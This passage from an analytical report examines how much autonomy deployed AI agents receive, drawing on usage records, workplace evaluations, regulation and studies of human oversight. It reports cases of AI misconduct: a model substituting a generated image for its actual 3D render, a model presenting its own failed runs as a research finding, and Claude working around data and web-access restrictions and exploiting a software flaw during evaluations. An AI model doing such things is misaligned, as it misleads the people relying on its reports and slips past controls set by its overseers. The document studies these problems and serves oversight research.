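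The hour of checking is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed only 6.25%. A client who relied on that judge would have received substandard work in at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its crude 3D model. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to detect the substitution.

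On the index's projects, agents didn't succeed less often when the work took people longer. This complicates the earlier cost model for long tasks, which assumed that agents fail more often as tasks get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe a piece of music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. Time horizons are suitable for forecasting software work, where they fit the data, but not freelance work in general.

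#### One employer's own standard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the output against the criteria they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including those two, and found that none met the standard.

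Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the 41.3% comes from how Epoch chose its tasks. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show that people are needed for the rest. The sample is also one small organisation with a strong house style. Still, Epoch's staff are judging work they would have to put their names to, so their standard is more realistic than a blind comparison of two files.

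### What the person still adds

People contribute most before these tests begin. In the freelance tests, someone had already written the client's brief and gathered the files, and in the medical tests, someone had examined the patient and decided which findings to record. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole profession. An agent that can't find out what the client dislikes, or that the finance director has changed the plan, will produce competent work that doesn't meet the need.

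AI models are also still weak at choosing what to pursue and noticing when a result makes no sense. In Epoch's tests, models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments worth running. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, which a researcher reading only the write-up might have believed.

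AI's taste is improving but still limited. Fable 5 produced a much better engagement ring than earlier models, but its prongs were too crudely rounded for a jeweller to accept. Fable 5.1 can draw a basic chart, but when Hong and colleagues asked it for a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much to read. Across model generations, people have moved from correcting individual answers, as the bird-watchers did, to saying what they want and judging the result. This requires far fewer interruptions, so it suits agents better than copilots.

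The evidence on rare cases is thinnest, since a test with 240 projects contains few of them. The review formula shows why they could matter. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on routine cases and 59% of the time on the 5% that are unusual, for an overall accuracy of 97%. The reviewer from the earlier example, who corrects half the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers, would lower accuracy to 96.6% by reviewing everything. Reviewing only the unusual cases would raise it to 98%, with a twentieth of the work. But this requires a person or program to recognise unusual cases before the AI gets them wrong.

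## How much autonomy deployed systems are given

Forecasters depend mainly on AI companies' records of how customers use their products to learn how much autonomy systems are given, since experiments can show how well a system works alone but not whether people let it do so. These records cover far more work than any experiment could, but the richest ones belong to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents they are measuring and choose what to publish.

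### How long agents work between check-ins

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) timed turns in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

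Claude's longest turns nearly doubled in length over three months, while the median turn stayed about the same. Autonomy may have increased more than the median suggests, because new users were joining quickly and they tend to give Claude less freedom. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled within weeks and people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

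Unlike running time, the number of actions an agent takes per prompt doesn't depend on how fast the model is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. A prompt led to about 10 actions on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and sometimes to more than 100.

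Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each, compared with about five for novices. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert when asking for a script that reconciles accounts. The difference was smaller, but still present, when comparing similar kinds of work. The same product can therefore act more autonomously for one user than for another, even with identical settings.

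Businesses that build their own agents also give them little autonomy. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people working on 86 systems that were in use or in pilot trials. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said at most 10 and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of 20 detailed case studies, engineers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that was in an isolated test environment.

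These teams limited autonomy on purpose, mostly because they couldn't make the agents reliable enough. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design choice. Their study is better evidence of why firms limit agents than of how many still do. They recruited participants through their own networks and events, and even a random sample of 60 answers would have a margin of error of about 12 points. They also finished collecting data in November 2025, when many teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

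### From approving actions to interrupting them

At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

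Anthropic thinks people supervise Claude differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but interruptions replace only a small part of the checking that approval provided. If 9% of turns contain an interruption and a session has four turns, fewer than a third of sessions will contain one. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

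It's also unclear whether experience caused the change. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been willing to trust the agent from the start. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, so a high rate of automatic approval since then may also reflect people who never opened the settings.

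Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Part of the human involvement in these records therefore depends on how developers train the model. If they trained it to ask fewer questions, measured autonomy would rise even if users behaved the same way.

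#### Customers' own agents

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls made through its API, the connection that lets customers' software use Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as searching a database or sending a message. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for minimal ones (87%), perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

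The 73% is an upper bound on the share of calls with human involvement. Claude classified the calls, and when Anthropic's staff checked a sample, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates a user's message is processing text a human wrote, but nobody is directing it. The figure also counts any call where a human was involved "in some way", even if nobody had to approve the work before it took effect.

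The 0.8% figure sounds reassuring partly because it measures single actions, not how often an agent does something irreversible over a whole task. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they are probably concentrated in certain tasks, so most tasks would have none and a few would have many.

### Is Claude Code a copilot or an agent?

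For the June study, Anthropic used a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to Claude or the user. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

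In the sales-tax bug example, the programmer would decide that the discount comes before the tax and that refunds must keep working. Claude would find the file, write the correction and choose the tests. This division of work resembles hiring a contractor and is closer to using an autonomous agent than a copilot.

However, the 70% and 20% figures cover who made each choice but not who checked it. Most sessions in the February study didn't use full auto-approval, so in many of them Claude would have picked a command and then waited for a person to allow it. Such a session could be classed as agent use because Claude made the choices, or as copilot use because a person approved them. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it falls near the boundary between level 2, where the user shares the work, and level 3, where the user is mainly consulted.

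If people and Claude still divide the decisions in the same way but routine commands no longer wait for approval, the change of default makes Claude Code an autonomous agent in most new sessions, with new instructions about every ten actions. It is still far from an agent that works for days on one goal. Even when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it averaged about 16 actions per turn, only twice as many as when the user made most of the execution decisions.

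### Few users, most of the tokens

OpenAI's records show how much estimates of autonomy depend on what is counted. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of Codex, OpenAI's agent, with use of ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026.

| Group | Share of users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
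| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Codex generated most of the text in organisations, although fewer than one user in five had tried it. The average Codex user in these organisations generated about ten times as many tokens on Codex as the average user did on ChatGPT. Among engineers, Codex produced 88.3% of all output tokens, but its share of the average engineer's tokens was only 26.8%, because a minority of engineers produced most of the total.

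The choice of product is only a rough guide to autonomy. About 60% of Codex turns used an external tool, as did 22% of ChatGPT turns, so some people were using Codex just for conversation and others were having ChatGPT take actions. Johnston and colleagues warn that tool use is also imperfect evidence of autonomy, since a simple conversation can include a web search.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request for work that would take a skilled person at least eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times using a small sample of users who let OpenAI train on their data. The figures don't measure whether Codex finished the work or how often users made such requests.

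Most users outside OpenAI still ran one agent at a time, and about two thirds of organisational users never ran two at once over a week. At OpenAI, nearly 29% of staff who used Codex ran five or more at once. Someone supervising five agents can't follow every step each one takes, so running agents in parallel is a fairly good sign that a person has stopped using them as copilots.

Copilots, including chat, can lose share to agents for years while people do more work with them. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, found that use of ChatGPT's business edition grew rapidly through March 2026, both because more firms adopted it and because existing customers used it more.

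Evidence from other companies is thinner. Staufer and colleagues rate Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, at levels 4 to 5, the highest autonomy in their index. Once started, Comet doesn't stop for approval before sensitive operations, unlike ChatGPT's agent. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that people use Comet mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. So highly autonomous products exist outside programming, but a product's rating can't show how much work people give it.

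On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to Anthropic. This measures how widely agents are used, not how much autonomy they have, because a project where an agent made one small change under close supervision could count the same as one that agents largely maintain.

### The deployment overhang

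Anthropic argues from its February figures that there is a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, autonomy could rise quickly without better models, as users and employers relax outdated limits.

The longest Claude Code turns grew steadily across model releases. If capability alone set the limit, they should have jumped with each new model, so Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also mattered. But people switch models at different times and take a while to learn what a new one can do, so a sudden gain in capability could also make turns lengthen gradually.

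Anthropic also cites data on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that people can intervene less without getting worse results. It's weaker evidence that the model could handle more autonomy than it is given, since staff may have intervened less because the model had improved. In that case, autonomy would have kept pace with capability.

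METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is a time horizon, which measures how long a person would need for a task, while the Claude Code figure measures how long Claude ran. METR's tests also had no user who could interrupt and no real consequences.

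The gap depends on how fast Claude works.

| Claude's speed compared with a person's | Human work done in a 42-minute turn |
|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.4 hours |
| 7 times faster | 4.9 hours |
| 20 times faster | 14 hours |

At seven times human speed, the longest turns already matched the time horizon, and at higher speeds they exceeded it. The 45-second median doesn't settle whether there is an overhang, because many requests are small, and a short turn is evidence of an overhang only if Claude could usefully have kept going.

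Most employers also need a success rate well above 50%. An agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. If it is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 46 minutes. Some of the apparent gap between what agents can do and the autonomy they are given may therefore be sensible caution.

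OpenAI's records provide better evidence that something other than capability limits autonomy. Codex's share of tokens ranged from 16.5% for individuals to 99.8% for OpenAI's staff. Johnston and colleagues point out that people with the same model should use it in similar ways if capability alone determined use. Differences in the groups' work must explain some of the gap, but they make it harder to explain changes within OpenAI over time. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide effort to train staff and collect feedback.

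An overhang therefore probably exists, at least in organisations that haven't trained staff to use agents or given agents access to their files. These sources don't establish its size. To measure it, researchers would have to take work that people currently supervise closely, let agents do it alone, and compare the results.

### Augmentation and automation in the Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index is the longest public series on how people divide work with AI. It sorts conversations with Claude into augmentation, where the user works with Claude to refine a task, learn something or check something, and automation, where the user hands the task over. Automation includes requests such as "translate this document" and exchanges in which the user keeps giving feedback, such as asking for an email to sound more casual.

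Automation in this sense covers much more than the use of autonomous agents. Translating a paragraph may take one step, after which the user reads the result. Conversely, a user might spend an hour refining a plan with an agent that then works alone all night.

| Index report | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 57% augmentation, 43% automation | Not covered |
| September 2025 | Less augmentation than in the next report | Mostly automation |
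| January 2026 | 52% augmentation, 45% automation | Mostly automation |
| Report on February 2026 usage | Slightly more augmentation | Sharply less automation |
| June 2026 | No overall split in the main text | No overall split in the main text |

The 2025 starting point comes from a research catalogue's entry on Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), *Anthropic Economic Index Report*. Anthropic (2025) added the API in September. In January 2026, Anthropic said augmentation had risen to just over half of chat conversations. Its blog post *Anthropic Economic Index Reveals How AI Reshapes Work* (2026) gives the exact percentages. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) described the split as about 50/50.

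The first two reports would have supported a forecast of steadily increasing automation in chat, but the next two showed a rise in augmentation. Anthropic's (2026) report on February 2026 usage found that coding was moving out of the chat product and into more automated work through the API, where Claude Code had become a large share of the traffic. The rise in augmentation therefore doesn't show that people were taking work back from AI.

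When users move coding work from chat to Claude Code, the chat figures can change even if the remaining users behave as before. Suppose chat has 400 coding conversations, 60% of them automated, and 600 others, 40% of them automated, which makes 48% automated overall. If half of the coding conversations move to Claude Code, the automated share of chat falls to 45%, and chat looks more collaborative because some users have switched to an agent.

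The sharp fall in API automation is harder to interpret. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, which the Index labels as separate tasks. A long autonomous job may now appear as a series of fragments, some of which look like collaboration. The API figures also combine different uses, from customer-service systems to individual programmers' work, so a change in the mix could lower the average even if no individual use became less automated.

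In chat, unlike in Claude Code, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were more likely to refine their work with it and less likely to hand over whole tasks. Their conversations were also more successful. Anthropic had previously suggested that sophisticated users might automate more. Experience may not explain the difference, since early users may differ from later ones in other ways, such as their jobs, and those who had poor results may have left. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that everyone gives AI more autonomy as they get used to it.

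By June 2026, so much use had moved to long-running agents that Anthropic began sampling usage continuously instead of in single weeks, and grouped ordinary chat with Cowork, its agent for office work. It kept its existing 1-to-5 measure of how much autonomy users give Claude. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork combined, and most of that gap remained when people were making the same kinds of things. The report used the old categories mainly to link people's habits to their answers in a new survey.

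In mid-November, Anthropic still listed 26 June as the Index's last update, so there was no autumn figure. The series is too short and inconsistent to support a trend line. A forecasting question that relies on it should specify the product, the definition of automation, and how it would resolve if Anthropic changes either.

### AI companies in autumn 2026

The newest detailed figures come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which reported in October that agents working interactively with staff logged six hours in August for every hour employees worked. The combined hours of all agents did not exceed employees' hours until March. The six-to-one ratio leaves out agents that run entirely on their own, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, so the ratio for all agents is higher.

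Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. By Amdahl's law, eliminating that wait would make the average session five times faster. This is the pressure to remove people that Gwern predicted, though it may be weaker than it looks, because an overnight wait matters little if the agent's work isn't urgent. Hochstein (2026) observes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

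The wait also means that people were still deciding what happened next in these sessions, increasingly as managers. The share of interactive sessions spent managing agents, for instance by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Much of it presumably goes unread, so a person can be in constant contact with agents and still check only part of what the agents do.

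Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual employers because their staff know the models well, and OpenAI places no limit on how much its employees use them. Johnston and colleagues found that OpenAI's own usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in June 2026, suggesting a lag of roughly six to eleven months. OpenAI's non-technical departments made their fastest shift to Codex in April 2026. If the same lag applied, a similar shift would reach outside organisations between about October 2026 and March 2027. But a law firm with confidential files and no engineers to build monitoring tools may not follow the same pattern.

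Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If that is typical, many firms will have to redesign jobs before they can benefit from more autonomous agents, and that takes longer than changing an agent's settings. However, the companies were all Anthropic's customers, and interviews can't measure what share of the companies' work agents do alone.

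### What usage records leave out

Some gaps in what Anthropic can see make systems look more autonomous than they are. For example, an agent may draft a reply to a customer through the API, and Anthropic can't see that a clerk reads it before it is sent. Anthropic also can't always distinguish tests from real work, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions in its February sample were security tests.

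Other gaps in the data make deployed systems look less autonomous than they are. A company can schedule an agent to start every night without anyone typing a prompt. Anthropic left this kind of use out of its June study, though it acknowledged that such use makes up a substantial share of activity. OpenAI excluded automated batches from its figures on running time. The interactive records therefore omit many of the systems that best fit the definition of an autonomous agent. Nobody has published enough to tell whether this omission has a larger or smaller effect than unseen human review.

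Most of these measurements also rely on the vendor's own AI, Claude, to judge who made a decision, how expert the user was and whether the session succeeded. In the June study, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude classified as creating or modifying code. This supports Claude's judgement about the type of work, but there is no comparable record of who made each decision. A new version of the classifier could also change the results even if users haven't changed.

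Finally, software dominates the records. Programming accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls in the February study, partly because coding takes many steps. If one coding agent makes 500 calls and 100 email agents make five each, the coding agent provides half of the calls but is only about 1% of the agents. Programmers can also test an agent's work by running it, which lawyers and doctors usually can't. *How are AI agents used?* adds that existing studies focus on US platforms and that there is little evidence from Chinese ones.

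Official business surveys could reach firms outside any one AI vendor's customer base. For this forecast, they would need to ask a random sample of firms who approves the AI's work and at what point, since asking only whether a firm uses AI would count copilots and agents together. Pan and colleagues are planning to audit deployed systems directly, which could identify both systems where a clerk reads every reply and agents that run every night.

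## Laws, incidents and the quality of human supervision

Laws, lawsuits and accidents can keep a clerk approving an AI agent's replies even after the agent could work without her. But boredom and lack of practice can lead her to approve whatever appears on the screen, and usage records can show that she approved a reply but not whether she read it. A forecaster therefore has to ask both whether a person will be in the loop and how much that person will control.

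### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act probably contains the broadest legal requirement for human oversight of AI. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, those overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret the output, guard against trusting it too much, and override or reverse it.

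Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it leaves room for both copilots and autonomous agents. An agent that works alone while a trained employee watches a dashboard, ready to stop it, could comply. The rules are stricter for systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

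Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, doesn't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the part of the Act containing it as postponed. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities have made compliance harder than expected. The law firm DLA Piper says high-risk systems in listed fields such as education, employment, law enforcement and justice must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

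By the end of 2027, Article 14 will have applied for only four weeks. It also won't cover most of the coding agents that dominate the usage records, because ordinary programming isn't one of the listed fields. It should carry a lot of weight in a forecast of how recruiters will use AI in 2029, but almost none in a forecast about programmers.

The Act also exempts a system in the listed fields if it does only preparatory work or a narrow procedural task and does not profile people. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products as assistants to a human decision-maker, however customers use them.

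### Decisions that only licensed people may make

Some sector rules go further and name who must decide. Medicare requires a physician to do the final read of a scan. A California law that took effect in 2025 allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary.

The California rule requires a physician to decide refusals but not approvals. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and its software approves 800 and sends the other 200 to a physician. The software is an autonomous agent for the approvals and a copilot for the rest. A forecaster who knew only that "a physician must decide" would wrongly count the 800 approvals as copilot use.

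Rules for public bodies can be looser still. Australia's *Agentic AI addendum*, a technical standard for government agencies, requires a human either in the loop or "on the loop", which it describes as systems running autonomously while people observe and intervene when needed. An agency can therefore meet the human oversight requirement with an autonomous agent.

### Who pays when an agent errs

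Nobody can sue an AI system, so courts have to find a responsible person or company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims decision binds no other court, but its reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that issues refunds itself.

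A customer will usually claim against the business that deployed the agent. Whether that business can recover the money from the vendor depends on their contract, and software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation from the maker of defective software for injuries, damaged belongings or lost data without proving negligence. The directive wouldn't help an online shop that lost revenue because an agent miscalculated its sales tax.

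The supervisor can also end up with the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over.

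Liability can lead a company to keep people in the loop either to catch mistakes it would have to pay for or to take the blame for them. In the second case, the company wants someone to sign off but has little reason to give that person enough time to read what they are approving.

### The security agencies' advice

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), a co-author, announced the guidance on 1 May.

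The agencies want a person to approve any action that could do serious damage or is hard to undo, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Organisations should increase autonomy in stages and reduce it after failures.

In one scenario, an agent that installs security updates has permission to change almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Requiring approval to delete logs would stop this without slowing the updates.

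The agencies would accept approval by several AI agents for actions with moderate stakes, and would add a human only when the stakes are high. So even this cautious advice lets AI check much of the work done by AI. The agencies also acknowledge that AI agents can act faster than people can monitor them, so live monitoring is a weak substitute for approval beforehand.

The guidance isn't binding, so a software company can ignore it. It will probably matter more in government and critical infrastructure, or if insurers and courts start treating it as the standard of reasonable care. The agencies advise caution until security practices and standards mature, so the guidance better supports a forecast that autonomous agents will be delayed than one that copilots will dominate permanently.

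### Autonomy withdrawn after incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behaviour much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

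Anthropic removed live web access from its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). A developer can evidently restrict its agents even when they have done little damage.

Anthropic limited what Claude could reach, which is different from having a person approve each step. An agent cut off from the live web can still take hundreds of unchecked steps inside a test environment. Trading firms also chose automatic limits after Knight Capital's collapse. After an incident, companies may prefer to restrict what agents can reach rather than return to copilots, because such restrictions don't slow every task.

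After an incident in August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised users to keep a person reviewing and approving what agents do. Companies would have to pay for this review, which makes the advice harder to follow.

Incidents may also become more common even as agents become safer. If agents make half as many serious mistakes per task but do ten times as many tasks, the number of serious mistakes rises fivefold. The public and regulators react to the cases they hear about, so restrictions could tighten while the error rate falls.

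### How supervision wears down

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described the "irony of automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves rare, difficult cases to the operator, but it removes the daily practice that would prepare the operator to handle them. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing agents makes people worse overseers.

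Approval fatigue is one reason human supervision gets worse. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a working day and makes one dangerous request a month, its user approves about 2,000 safe requests for each one she should refuse. Approving is nearly always right, so she gets into the habit of clicking yes without reading. Loss of skill also weakens supervision, but more slowly. People who stop writing code or drafting contracts get worse at spotting mistakes in them, and newcomers may never learn how.

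Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A developer might train an agent to produce work that users approve. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, the agent learns to write more of them, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. This could happen without anyone intending it, though Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has occurred.

Their paper bases its argument on other people's research, some of which is remote from supervising an agent. For example, they cite reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which doesn't measure how well they can review a contract. There is more direct evidence of lost skill in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI. When doctors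 worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

When the AI is good, even a modest decline in the quality of review can make a reviewer useless. By the earlier review formula, a person who wrongly changes 2% of a 95%-accurate AI's right answers improves its work only if she corrects more than 38% of its errors.

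Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user must keep in mind. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first argument is convincing, but the second is less so, because a better agent may also make fewer mistakes for a tired supervisor to miss.

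The many remedies suggested for approval fatigue include planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotating staff, and having people regularly do the work without AI. Two others would make a product more autonomous: letting the agent take low-risk actions without asking, and having it finish a whole unit of work before a person reviews it. Approval fatigue is therefore an argument both for better copilots and for replacing them with agents.

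### How developers supervise coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All of them used agents at work at least weekly, and most had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They set permissions, wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. They also drafted a plan with the agent and divided the job into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched it work. Two found that correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

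Most of the discussion was about review at the end, where Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a true account of what it did | The agent may have departed from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | The tests may be incomplete or mistaken |
| Skim the code, summary and explanation | Small errors are easy to miss |
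| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The reviewer can't recognise a mistake |

The second shortcut is risky when the agent writes its own tests. In the sales-tax example, the agent could mistakenly calculate the tax before the discount in both the code and the test. The test would then pass, and the shop would go on overcharging its customers.

Developers supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One who worked on a large shared system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a prototype. But one had also released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it looked legitimate. Usage records would not distinguish that review from an expert's.

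Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary because agents produce more output than anyone can read. Their interviews are good evidence that experienced developers use these shortcuts, but a sample of 17 people, recruited largely through personal contacts, is not enough to estimate how common each one is. Interviews also can't measure how many errors got through. The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, so reviewing the work of today's longer-running agents is probably harder.

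### Less supervision or a different kind?

The interviews support Anthropic's view that experienced people supervise differently. They also describe the work developers do before a run, which counts of approvals and interruptions leave out. A rule that blocks deletion works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, while a reviewer becomes less reliable when tired. Someone who replaces 50 approvals with one well-chosen restriction may therefore have more control than before.

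Restrictions on agents stop only the failures that someone foresaw, and an agent may get past them, as Claude's workarounds on real websites show. People also don't always set them carefully. One developer used the default agent mode, and several felt they had little control over how the agent worked.

It's therefore reasonable to believe that experienced users have moved their effort earlier in the process, but nobody has shown that this catches as many errors. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in work supervised in each style.

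### Copilots on paper, agents in practice

A rule about who must approve the work and the control that person has can differ in either direction.

| | The person checks the work | The person barely checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule requires approval | A radiologist studies every scan | A claims reviewer approves a long queue unread |
| No rule requires approval | A developer reads every line an agent wrote | An agent runs overnight and nobody reads the log |

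When a claims reviewer approves a copilot's recommendations without reading them, the copilot is in practice an autonomous agent. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software was a simple matching program, and Cigna disputed the account, but the example shows that a required signature can involve very little review.

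An outsider can use staffing numbers to judge roughly whether reviewers have time to check an agent's decisions properly. Suppose a company has five reviewers who each spend six hours a day approving an agent's decisions, and the agent makes 3,000 decisions a day. That leaves 36 seconds for each decision. If a proper check takes four minutes, the reviewers can properly check at most 450 decisions, or 15%, even though they approve all 3,000.

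Courts sometimes treat a decision as automated even when a human formally makes it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender decides whether to grant the loan. Rulings like this could push companies to give reviewers more time, or to stop claiming that humans make the decisions and seek permission for full automation.

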